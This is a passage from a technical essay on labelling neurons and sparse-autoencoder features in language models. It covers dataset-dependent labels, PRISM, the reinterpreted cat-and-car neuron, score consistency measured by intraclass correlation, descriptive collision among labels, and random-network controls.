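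The usual labelling procedure can produce the same mistake even for a feature with a definite function. Suppose a feature is active on all plural nouns, but a little more strongly on those central to the passage. The procedure ranks passages by activation and keeps the top few. In a collection of recipes, these contain "carrots" and "onions", and in law reports they contain "plaintiffs" and "damages". The analyst sees only these passages, so she chooses a label that fits them, "ingredients" for the recipes and "terms in a lawsuit" for the law reports.

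Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept can be present in the activations. With a *global* concept, moving in some direction from any starting point leads to more and more sentences about it. A *dataset-level* concept also has a direction, but only within the region where one dataset's sentences lie. A *local* concept is a cluster without such a direction. For example, sentences about mathematics may sit together even if no direction leads to more mathematical sentences.

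To look for the first two, they divided each collection into five equal groups, from the examples that activated a given neuron least to those that activated it most, and checked whether a word became steadily more common or steadily rarer from group to group. This would happen by chance 1.7 percent of the time in one collection. It happened for 23 to 30 percent of the pairs of neuron and word, depending on the collection, but for only 1.9 percent in all four collections at once. Even 1.9 percent is far above chance, because four steady trends would occur together less than once in a million times if the collections were independent. So BERT does have global directions, but most of the trends that hold in one collection fail in another.

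A label such as "song titles" may therefore describe neuron 221 accurately only on Quora questions, but labels rarely include the dataset they apply to.

### Sampling artefact or change of job?

A label may change with the text for two reasons. The feature may do the same thing everywhere, with each collection showing only part of it, as with the ingredients and the lawsuits. Or the feature may do different things in different kinds of text.

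When two collections of examples suggest different labels for a feature, the analyst can test whether both labels are parts of a broader one by putting words from each collection in the setting of the other. If the feature is active on "plaintiffs" in a recipe and "carrots" in a law report, but never on the singular forms, then both labels were parts of "plural nouns". If it is active on "keys" in a novel but not on "keys" in a computer program, where the word is the name of a function, then its response depends on the domain, and a larger sample of novels would not have shown this.

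A feature can also respond to the same words in prose and code while later layers use it differently in each. For example, it might help choose "are" over "is" in prose and help predict a bracket in code. Reading passages won't reveal this difference, so the analyst has to ablate the feature in each domain and compare the effects, or trace which parts of the network use it.

The analyst should also compare activation strengths across collections, because the top ten activations in one may be weak compared with those in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that, across all neurons and pairs of collections, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in only 38 percent of cases. In the rest, the analyst was comparing stronger activations with weaker ones. If the ranges overlap but the examples have unrelated content, she needs a broader label or more than one.

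### Giving a feature several labels

It seems reasonable to give a neuron more than one label, since Geva and colleagues (2020) found an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns per neuron in a small language model. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) built a procedure that gives every feature five labels. For each feature, they took 1,000 passages of web text spread across the top 1 percent of its activations. They sorted these into five clusters by similarity of meaning, then had a language model label each cluster from the 20 passages that activated the feature most.

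They scored a label by having a language model write ten texts that fit it, then checking whether the feature was more active on those than on 1,000 random texts. As with the detection score, 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For comparison, they also scored labels from earlier methods, which give one description per feature.

| Features | Earlier method | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
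|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The 0.85 is impressive, but it is the score of the best of five labels, and picking the best of five raises the score by chance alone. With ten texts against 1,000, the score of a worthless label varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so the best of five worthless labels would average about 0.61. The neurons in both models score above that, and many probably do have at least one good label in the set. The SAE features score no higher than that. The *typical* PRISM label for a GPT-2 XL neuron is about as good as the single label from the older method.

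PRISM also divides the passages into five clusters however many meanings the feature has, so the five labels are evidence of several meanings only if they differ substantially. OpenAI had listed one GPT-2 XL neuron as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM's labels for it included both quantities and indefinite articles. For an SAE feature in Gemma, all five labels were about time. Seven people labelled and rated the clusters for eight features, and they mostly agreed with the automatic measure about which features were varied and which were uniform.

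This removes one cause of the neuron 221 problem, because the analyst no longer has to fit everything into one phrase. But all the passages still come from one web crawl and from the top 1 percent of activations. Kopf and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss patterns that are rare in the text it samples.

### The cat-and-car neuron, read again

Such findings helped turn researchers from neurons to dictionaries. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) cites the BERT result as one reason for the shift, but in the paper's own experiments a neuron added two unrelated concepts to the model's output at once in about 1 percent of cases or fewer.

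The most famous polysemantic neuron is 4e:55 in the image model InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. It responds to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata helped make it famous as a co-author of *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020). In October 2026 he reversed his position, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread this neuron and the other well-known cases, and that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1.

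On the new reading, neuron 4e:55 detects V shapes. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an article on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), explains why people had mistaken the neuron for an animal detector. Researchers used to have a program generate the image that activated a neuron most strongly. InceptionV1 had trained on many photographs of cats and dogs, and the program tended to add whiskers and fur to its images. Cammarata's team constrained the program to activate the network along the same paths as real photographs do. They also looked at what pushes the neuron furthest in the negative direction. Foxes' pointed faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces push it in the negative direction.

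The neuron's weights hadn't changed, so the new label came entirely from a new way of examining it. But the two labels imply different responses. "Cats and cars" gives no reason to expect a response to flames, and it implies that a round-faced cat should activate the neuron, whereas "V shapes" implies that it should not. If the reported images are representative, the network's behaviour favours one label over the other, so the change looks more like correcting a measurement error with a better instrument than like the observer supplying a new meaning. The evidence would be stronger if people who didn't know the hypothesis had chosen new photographs and researchers had used the label to predict the responses in advance.

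Cammarata's more general explanation for neurons with several apparent jobs is harder to test. He calls it recursive generalisation. A neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as training continues. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would call the neuron polysemantic, while someone who followed its training could say it had one job or three. With enough intermediate steps, one can connect almost any two things. Leiphone's article links yellow rapeseed flowers to broccoli through dogs in flower fields. Such a chain would be evidence only if someone predicted the next step before it appeared.

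A retraining experiment tests the disagreement with superposition more directly. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. If networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they have too few neurons, those ten should have been hard to interpret. According to Leiphone's article, all ten were interpretable but coarser, with one neuron for curves and rings replacing ten detectors for curves at particular angles.

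Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron "poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. (Each neuron has two poles, one for positive activations and one for negative.) Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. In 2023, OpenAI's automated project, which he started, found about 1.7 percent of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The model, the tools and the standard of success have all changed since then, so we cannot attribute the difference to better tools alone. Cammarata warns that the share depends on how weak an activation one includes and on what one counts as "one thing". A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

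Other researchers quoted in the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) question how much this changes. Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds it interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton could be right even if most neurons have good labels, because a list of parts doesn't explain how they work together.

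### Sorting a neuron's activity by what the network does with it

Cammarata's colleagues at the company Goodfire followed with a more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model that sends each token through a few of its many "expert" subnetworks. The network's arithmetic singles out the individual neurons in these subnetworks, which is not true of the places in BERT's summary list.

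PRISM groups passages by how similar their content is. Tigges and colleagues instead trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron on a given occasion and which later neurons use its output. They group occasions with similar connections and call each group a mode. This can separate a sampling artefact from a change in the neuron's function, because two passages on different topics belong to one mode if the network handles them in the same way. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for the overwhelming share of their causal effect. Exceptions included a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes. An analyst who worked only from weather reports might well have labelled this neuron "tornado".

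AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, and Tigges and colleagues tested these in three ways. First, a judge given the description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. This is the easiest test, since random text is usually about something else and a vague label is enough. In a harder test, the judge simulated the neuron's activations token by token where the neuron was highly active. Replacing the ablated neuron with these simulated values reversed 73 percent of the recoverable damage from the ablation. Finally, the judge used the description to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. A label like "song titles" for neuron 221, which fits only the collection it came from, would probably fail this last test.

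The complaint about BERT still applies in part. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that everything depends on which prompts and documents Goodfire used. People want to interpret models so that they can predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which are rare in ordinary text. The post recommends tests on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards), developers' system prompts, odd tokens that make models misbehave, and invented patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. It also proposes judging a label by whether it helps someone predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt would. The text that the judge wrote partly addresses this objection because it was new. But the judge wrote it to fit the label, so it could not reveal a second function that the label had missed.

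A neuron may also do something at weak activations that its strongest examples don't show. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons exert most of their influence in the top and bottom 3 percent of their range, and that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. If that holds generally, an analyst who reads only the strongest examples misses little. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 percent rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needed 21.5 percent of its neurons on each token and the smallest needed 37.9 percent, compared with 7.8 percent in the Goodfire model that Tigges and colleagues tested. Even in the largest Gemma 3 model, then, the average neuron matters on 21.5 percent of tokens, and a label written from the 6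 percent at the two ends of its range leaves out most of those tokens.

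## Does the label depend on who writes it and how it is scored?

Even when the passages are well chosen, an explainer has to describe them and a judge has to score the description. Van der Ben and colleagues varied both steps. Most features kept similar detection scores when they replaced one explainer with another, but when they gave the same explainer a different set of ten passages, a feature's first score barely predicted its second.

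### The same feature with a different score

The team took SAE features from two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and changed one part of the labelling procedure at a time:

- The corpus: a mixed collection called the Pile, a second collection of web text called C4, Wikipedia, or computer code.
- The draw: five random sets of ten passages, all from the 100 that activated the feature most.
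- The explainer: Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini.
- The wording: the original label or one of three paraphrases.

Gemini Flash then scored every label by detection, simulation, fuzzing and purity. In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's activations, and the score is their correlation with the real ones. In fuzzing, the judge has to spot wrongly marked words. For purity, it rates how clearly each text expresses the label, and the score is high if the texts that express it also activate the feature most.

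To measure consistency, van der Ben and colleagues used the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between features:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The first variance is between features, and the second is among one feature's scores as the procedure changes. Suppose one feature scores 0.9 and another 0.5. If they get these scores on every draw, all the variance is between features and the ICC is 1. If their scores are swapped on half of the draws, both average 0.7, so none of the variance is between features and the ICC is 0. (Estimates from real data can be slightly negative.) By a common rule of thumb, an ICC under 0.5 is poor and one over 0.75 is good.

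| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

(The first number in each pair is for Pythia and the second for Apertus.)

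The low figures for corpus are ambiguous, because a feature may really be easier to describe on one kind of text, as with the BERT neuron that looked like a detector of song titles on text from Quora. That explanation doesn't apply to a new draw from the same corpus, where it shouldn't matter which ten of a feature's top 100 passages the explainer reads.

Part of the trouble with detection is that the test used only ten active and ten inactive passages. A single changed answer moved the score by 0.05, about the same as the standard deviation across features in the draw experiment. Such a test could not separate the features well even if each had a fixed quality. Paulo and colleagues used 200 passages, so one answer moved their score by 0.005. The small test also makes rankings unreliable. Although the two explainers' detection scores agreed well overall, their lists of the ten best features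 shared only about one feature for Pythia and two or three for Apertus, probably in part because many features were tied.

Simulation has a different problem, which is that its average score over all features changed from draw to draw. The five draws averaged 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. The draws rank in the same order on both models even though the models are unrelated, so something the two experiments shared, perhaps the random numbers that picked the passages, probably made the third draw easy and the fifth one hard. The version of the ICC used for draws treats a shift like this as noise even if every feature moves by the same amount, which makes the near-zero figures look somewhat worse than they are. However, the order of the features changed as well. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped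 with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict.

Fuzzing scores were inconsistent even when only the label's wording changed, so they must depend on something besides its meaning. Simulation and detection scores were much more consistent. Gemini Flash both wrote and judged the paraphrases, which could have inflated this consistency, but when GPT-4o-mini wrote them instead, the ICC on Pythia was still 0.80 for simulation and 0.87 for detection. The judge was always the same model, so the experiment doesn't show how much scores depend on the judge.

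These swings matter most to people who use the scores to compare SAE designs. Design accounted for 15 percent of the variance in detection scores on Apertus, while corpus and draw together accounted for 63 percent. For every other combination of score and model, design accounted for 3 percent or less. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating any such comparison with new draws and reporting the ICC with it.

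### Do the labels agree?

A feature's score can vary widely even when its label is stable. Pythia's feature 2208 got the label "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", or a close variant, on all five draws, but its simulation scores ran from −0.18 to 0.73. The difference in scores came from the passages in the test.

To check this for all features, the team used a program that turns each label into a list of numbers and scores how similar the lists are, with 1 for a complete match. Labels from different draws averaged 0.89 for Pythia and 0.88 for Apertus, and labels from different explainers averaged 0.85 and 0.84. But labels can score nearly as high with nothing obvious in common. The label for feature 4081 of Apertus was about titles and headings on the Pile, the ends of phrases on C4, passive constructions on Wikipedia, and comments in assembly language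 (a low-level programming language) on code. The average similarity of these four labels was 0.81.

A pair of explainers with a similarity of 0.85 might therefore agree completely or hardly at all. Interpreting this number requires knowing how similar the labels of two *unrelated* features are. A better test would give the judge each explainer's label in turn for the same feature, with the same new passages, and count how often its answers differ. Equal detection scores wouldn't show that the labels agree, since two labels could each be right about 16 passages out of 20 and wrong about a different four.

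### One label for 101 features

Even an accurate label that every analyst agrees on may not identify a particular feature, because several features can share it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, found only 235 different labels among those that Samuel Marks and colleagues had written by hand for 722 SAE features in two language models. 82 percent of the features shared their label with at least one other, which McCann calls descriptive collision. The label "plural nouns" alone covered 101 features at 18 sites in the two models.

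The labelers often noticed differences between features that their labels left out. Their notes on the plural-noun features mention algebra, scientific writing, several languages, and the prediction of "are" and "were". Nobody would notice if the invented feature that later layers use as a hint of a list were added to this group.

McCann measures the loss with descriptive resolution, the amount of information a label gives about which feature it belongs to. If there are $N$ features, and $n_a$ of them have label $a$, the resolution in bits is

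$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

Picking out one of eight features takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If four of them share a label and the other four each have their own, then half of the time the label leaves four candidates, which is 2 bits of uncertainty, and the other half of the time it leaves one candidate and no uncertainty. The remaining uncertainty averages 1 bit, so the labels provide 2 of the 3 bits.

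Identifying one of 722 features takes 9.50 bits of information, and the hand-written labels provide 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits are equivalent to a typical label leaving about seven equally likely features to choose from. Almost a third of the loss comes from the label "plural nouns", which 101 features share and which therefore contributes (101/722) × log₂ 101, or about 0.93 bits.

These figures depend a good deal on the collection. Nearly all of its 15 most common labels are about grammatical number or gender, and randomly chosen features would presumably share labels less often. But McCann counted labels as the same only if they matched word for word, so "promotes plural verbs", "predicts plural verbs" and "promotes plural verb forms" count as three labels for 41 features, though they may well mean the same thing. McCann expects language models to produce at least as many collisions as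 people do but did not measure this. Word-for-word matches might be rarer because models tend to write longer labels, but two long labels can be equally vague.

Despite the collision, "plural nouns" may be true of all 101 features. Some may carry the same information from one layer to the next, as McCann acknowledges, and could then reasonably share a label. But a claim such as "the model uses its plural-noun feature to choose the verb" is unclear because it could refer to any of the 101. The person who wrote the label chose how specific to make it, so this is the weak kind of observer dependence.

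### Telling a feature from its neighbours

A detection test can't reveal a collision between two features that have the same label and are active on the same test passages, because the judge receives identical material for both and their scores are identical. An explainer rewarded only for detection has no incentive to state how a feature differs from its neighbours. McCann notes that a high score doesn't even show that the network learned the feature, since labels on networks with random weights can score about as well.

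McCann proposes a test called discrimination scoring:

1. For the feature in question, find the features that are active on the most similar set of texts.
2. For each of these neighbours, collect pairs of texts. In each pair, one text activates the feature but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not the feature.
3. Show the judge the feature's label and ask how likely each text is to activate the feature.
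4. Count how often the judge gives the higher probability to the right text.

Suppose one feature is active on plural nouns in algebra and its neighbour is active on plural nouns in recipes. If the label is "plural nouns", the judge has no reason to prefer "the vectors are orthogonal" to "the onions are soft", so it will be right about half the time. It should nearly always be right with the label "plural nouns in algebra". With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, the score is 0.75 if the judge picks the right text in 24 of the 32 pairs.

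McCann has not yet tried this on real labels. It would cost about 32 times as much as detection, and the score would depend on how one chooses the neighbours. It also couldn't separate two features that are always active on the same texts, even if they affect the output differently, because there would be no pairs to show the judge.

McCann also suggests a correction that needs less computation, dividing the detection score by the number of features that share the label. If 101 features shared an accurate "plural nouns" label, a detection score of 0.95 would fall to 0.95 / 101, or about 0.009. This penalty seems much too harsh for an accurate label and too easy to evade, since an explainer could add a different meaningless word to each label.

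### When the analyst already knows the story

Some published labels describe the role a component should play in someone's account of a task better than they describe what the component does. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) report this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They found it while testing an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that ran its own experiments to explain parts of language models. They compared the agent's explanations with those human experts had published earlier.

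Many of these parts were attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each token, a head assigns weights to the tokens it can draw on, and a larger weight means a larger contribution. One of the tasks was to continue sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". According to an earlier explanation, some heads detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and some copy the other name to the end.

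In 2024, Curt Tigges and other researchers labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends mainly to the token just before the current one. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 ordinary texts from the Pile and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42 percent of cases. A head with no preference among dozens of tokens would do this far less often, so the label describes a real tendency, but anyone using it to predict where the head attends would be wrong more often than right. In another task, where the model must remember which object is in which box, earlier researchers labelled a large group of heads "value fetchers", and several of them did not consistently fit that label.

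The roles that people assign to heads do follow something in the network, but only loosely. Haklay and colleagues checked the published groups of heads by swapping the weights of two heads and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. If two heads do the same job, the swap should make little difference. The researchers then scored how well each grouping matched these measurements, on a scale from −1 to 1. The experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on the five tasks tested, while random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

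An agent's agreement with a human expert is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agent may have learned the expert's answer in training. When the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the task with Mary and John, it listed the heads involved in GPT-2 and their published roles without running an experiment. For the task with objects in boxes, it guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

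To test whether Claude was using the evidence at all, the team mixed the experimental results for the Mary-and-John task with shuffled ones. Claude's explanations matched the published roles about as well as before until shuffled results made up more than 70 percent of the mixture, then matched them much less well. Memory alone therefore can't explain its answers. Memory may still have helped when there was less noise, or Claude may have recognized the pattern despite the noise.

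None of this isolates how an analyst's expectations affect a label. An experiment could do that by giving two analysts the same passages, telling only one what to expect, and comparing their labels. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

This experiment would be easy to run because researchers already give explainers hints. The prompt in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) begins with the subject of the papers the model learned from, followed by the passages. One could keep the passages and name the wrong subject. Van der Ben and colleagues asked their explainers for the pattern common to all the examples, which suggests that there is one, though they also told the explainers to say so if the pattern was unclear. A second experiment could leave out that suggestion and count how many features still get a single label.

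Studies of other kinds of explanation give some reason to expect an effect. In *HIVE* (2021), people who saw an explanation of an image classifier's prediction tended to believe the prediction was correct, even when it was wrong. *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations* (2021) points out that people find it easier to guess a model's decisions when the model behaves as they expect, so an explanation can seem more helpful than it is. But both papers concern a model's decisions, and labelling a feature is a different task.

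The closest thing to a test on features is *DECODE*, in which Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) watched three interpretability experts check machine-written labels. Two of the experts read the passages first and formed their own idea of the feature, while the third read the machine's phrases first. For one feature the phrase was "missing", and the third expert searched the passages for it, found few matches and rejected the label. Later the same expert noticed wording such as "citation omitted" and accepted it. This expert reversed two other judgments in the same way, while Kim and colleagues saw no such effect in the other two experts. With only three people, and no random choice of who read what first, this is only a hint that seeing a label first can lead an expert to reject a good one by looking for it too literally.

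### A smaller language for labels

One way to reduce the differences between analysts' labels is to give analysts fewer ways to say the same thing. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small formal language for labels. Its three basic elements represent an exact string, a word in all its forms, and a category of meaning such as colours. An analyst can combine these in sequence or as alternatives, make one optional, or restrict them to a context. A feature that responds to "expected to" and its variants gets the label `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]`, which stands for any form of "expect" followed by the exact word "to".

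The researchers had GPT-4o-mini label five features from each layer of GPT-2 Small, five times each, using a different random sample of passages each time. Two labels for the same feature were identical 33.6 percent of the time in the formal language, compared with 12.2 percent and 0.0 percent for two standard methods that use ordinary English.

Some of this improvement is automatic, since a language with only one possible label would give perfect consistency. The comparison is still informative because the formal labels scored about as well as the English ones on accuracy tests. About two thirds of the pairs still differed. Several formal labels can fit the same feature, and the language doesn't specify details such as whether "fruit" also covers "Fruit".

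Boggust and colleagues also tested the labels on 24 people with experience in AI. Participants read a label, then wrote three phrases they thought would activate the feature and one near miss they thought would not. They did as well or better with the formal label than with the English one on 9 of 12 features. One English label for "expected to" added that the phrase often indicates anticipation. This led a participant to offer a sentence about the *meaning* of "expected to" as a near miss, and it activated the feature strongly. But with the formal label for days of the week, many people wrote a single word such as "Monday", which activated the feature only slightly. The English label mentioned specific events, so people wrote whole sentences, which activated the feature more.

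Two features are more likely to share a label when the language is smaller, because a set of $k$ labels can provide at most $\log_2 k$ bits about which feature is meant. In Boggust and colleagues' example, two features in different layers of Gemma both respond to the word "Advertisement". They have slightly different English labels but identical formal labels. Boggust and colleagues count this as an advantage because it makes redundant features easy to find, but by McCann's measure it is a loss of resolution. Which of them is right depends on whether the user wants to group similar features or pick out a particular one.

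### Asking several analysts

Kim and colleagues instead kept the labels in ordinary English and collected more opinions. Their system, DECODE, shows an expert the passages for a feature, labels from three different explainers, and three scores for each label. The expert decides whether the labels are good and, if not, whether the explainers missed a pattern in the wording, missed one in the context, or had no coherent pattern to find. The system also flags pairs of features that split a concept arbitrarily. Once the expert has judged a small number of features, a classifier extends the judgments to the rest.

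Three experts each spent about two hours on the same 16,384 SAE features from Gemma 2 9B. Kim and colleagues compared the results with reference answers for 233 features, which one team member had settled with help from a language model. They scored the results by macro-F1, which has a maximum of 1. It rewards finding the members of each category without including others, and it gives all five categories equal weight.

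| Who or what decided | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert plus the classifier | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts plus the classifier | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts plus the classifier | 0.62 |

The automatic scores did worst on features with no coherent pattern. They identified only 10 percent of these and classed 58 percent as well explained, while the experts, with the classifier's help, identified between 67 and 87 percent. A machine-written label can therefore score well even when the feature has no coherent pattern to describe.

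The three-expert panel's score of 0.62 in the last row applies only to the 233 reference features, not to all 16,384. The reference features were the ones that at least one expert had judged personally, so when all three experts were combined, none of the answers in the test came from the classifier. On their own, the experts' personal judgments scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's extensions of them scored 0.23 to 0.29. Most of the improvement from adding experts came from replacing the classifier's answers with human ones, and voting on features that several experts had judged helped only a little. The reference answers are one careful researcher's opinion, so the scores measure agreement with that researcher.

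The experts agreed with one another moderately well. They differed mostly over how strict to be, since some accepted a loose pattern where others saw none. More passages might settle some of these cases, but in others the experts would first have to agree on how many exceptions a label may have.

Comparing neighbouring features also helped. One feature was active on "state". Another was active on "station", "static", "Stanford" and other words beginning with "sta", but not on "state". Each label looked accurate on its own, and an expert noticed the odd gap in the second feature only by comparing the two. Another expert wanted to type in new text and see whether a feature became active, because the passages on the screen could not settle every question about what the feature responds to.

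## Can a convincing label have nothing behind it?

A label can satisfy the judge and every human expert and still describe nothing the network has learned. Researchers use random controls to find out how often this happens. They run the whole analysis on a system that has learned nothing and check whether the labels still look good.

### A salmon in the scanner

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and supposedly asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found spots in the salmon's brain whose signal predicted the emotional situations, because it didn't correct for the number of spots tested. A test at the usual 5 percent level gives a false alarm one time in 20, so an analysis of 1,000 unrelated spots will flag about 50 of them. One common correction divides the threshold by the number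 of tests, which for 1,000 tests lowers it from 0.05 to 0.00005.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights. The input was 300 sentences from IMDb, a film website, each labelled positive or negative. Several directions in the network's activations correlated with sentiment at the 5 percent level, but the correlations were weak and would probably disappear after a correction for multiple comparisons. A probe trained on the activations also predicted the sentiment of new sentences better than chance. It could do this because even a random network gives "terrible" and "wonderful" different activations. The average over a sentence therefore keeps some information about its words, and the probe learned which words go with good reviews.

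*The Dead Salmons* distinguishes four ways for an explanation to fail. For the label "plural nouns", they would look like this:

- Estimation error: other passages or another seed would have led to a different label, or the analyst searched so many features that one was bound to match by luck.
- Misspecification: no label of the permitted kind fits well, as might happen with a feature that carries the 1 in a sum.
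- Non-identifiability: incompatible labels, such as "plural nouns" and "list under way", fit the evidence equally well.
- A claim that does not match the measurement: the analyst has only a detection score but reports that the network uses the feature to track plurality.

The BERT example combines estimation error with a mismatched claim. Ordinary statistical care reduces estimation error, and random controls catch many mismatched claims. Non-identifiability is harder to deal with, because it can remain even when the sample is large and the network has learned something.

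### Good labels from random networks

To test SAE labels against random controls, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One version had its trained weights, and another had the weights from before training. In two more, random numbers on the same scale replaced the trained weights, although one of these kept the trained embeddings. In a stricter control, the trained network received a new random list of numbers for every token, so even the same word had a different input each time.

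They labelled 100 features from each SAE and scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the strict control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest model, the random networks did noticeably worse than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model. The gap between trained and random networks was narrowest in the largest model, the one most like the models people want to interpret.

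The labels from random networks are easier to judge next to the passages that activated the features. One feature was active on the word "small" and got a label about adjectives of size. Another was active on "trainers", and its label mentioned people who train others, although one of the passages was about Asics running shoes. A third was active on "Stark" in "Starkville" and "Tony Stark", and its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

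Strange labels occur in trained networks as well as random ones. In the trained model, the example passages for one feature contained surnames such as Kreep, Kreber and Kreiger. Its label described words starting with "re", often indicating repetition, return or renewal, and scored 0.961. Presumably the letters "re" were enough for the judge to find the marked tokens, so the part about renewal didn't lower the score.

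There is a good reply to all this, which Heap and colleagues set out themselves. A random network does not destroy the structure of its input. Suppose that the input to a layer is a sum of a few entries from a dictionary $D$, in amounts $z$, and that the layer multiplies its input by a random matrix $W$:

$$x = Dz \quad\Rightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z$$

The amounts $z$ are the same before and after; only the directions change. If the input had an entry for "small", the output has one too, and an SAE can find it. Real layers also contain operations that a matrix can't express, but in small experiments random layers seemed to preserve this kind of structure and sometimes sharpen it.

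On this account, "small" is a true input-side label, but it would be a mistake to conclude that training put the feature there. "Small" came from the text, so a good label on a random network doesn't prove that the analyst supplied the meaning. "Authority over something", by contrast, must have come from the explainer, because neither the network nor the passages provide it.

Heap and colleagues found one measure that did separate the trained networks from the random ones. They used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "small" has an entropy of 0, while one equally active on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. The spread grew from layer to layer in the trained networks and stayed low in the random ones. Spread alone is weak evidence, since it was also high in the strict control, where the labels were useless.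 But only the trained networks had features with both a wide spread and a high score, such as one for parts of surnames that scored 0.90.

A high-scoring "plural nouns" label is better evidence of learning than a high-scoring "small" label, because nothing in a network with random weights and random embeddings makes "dogs" more like "theories" than like "dog".

### Random parts in the dictionary

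The SAE can also be partly random, even if the network is not. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used baselines that restricted what the SAE could learn, mainly on a trained Gemma 2 model. In one baseline, the dictionary's directions were random and fixed. In another, they started random and could move only a limited distance. In a third, the directions could change freely, but the encoder, which computes how active each entry is, had fixed random weights.

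| Test | Fully trained SAE | SAE with a random part |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Picking out a known concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't certify that an SAE has found meaningful features. That seems right, but most of the best results come from a "random" baseline whose directions could move quite far from where they started. Each had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction, where 1 means the same direction. That allows a similarity of 0.6 with another direction at right angles to the start. Two random directions in this model, which has 2,304 activations per layer, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. An SAE direction in this baseline could therefore learn a great deal.

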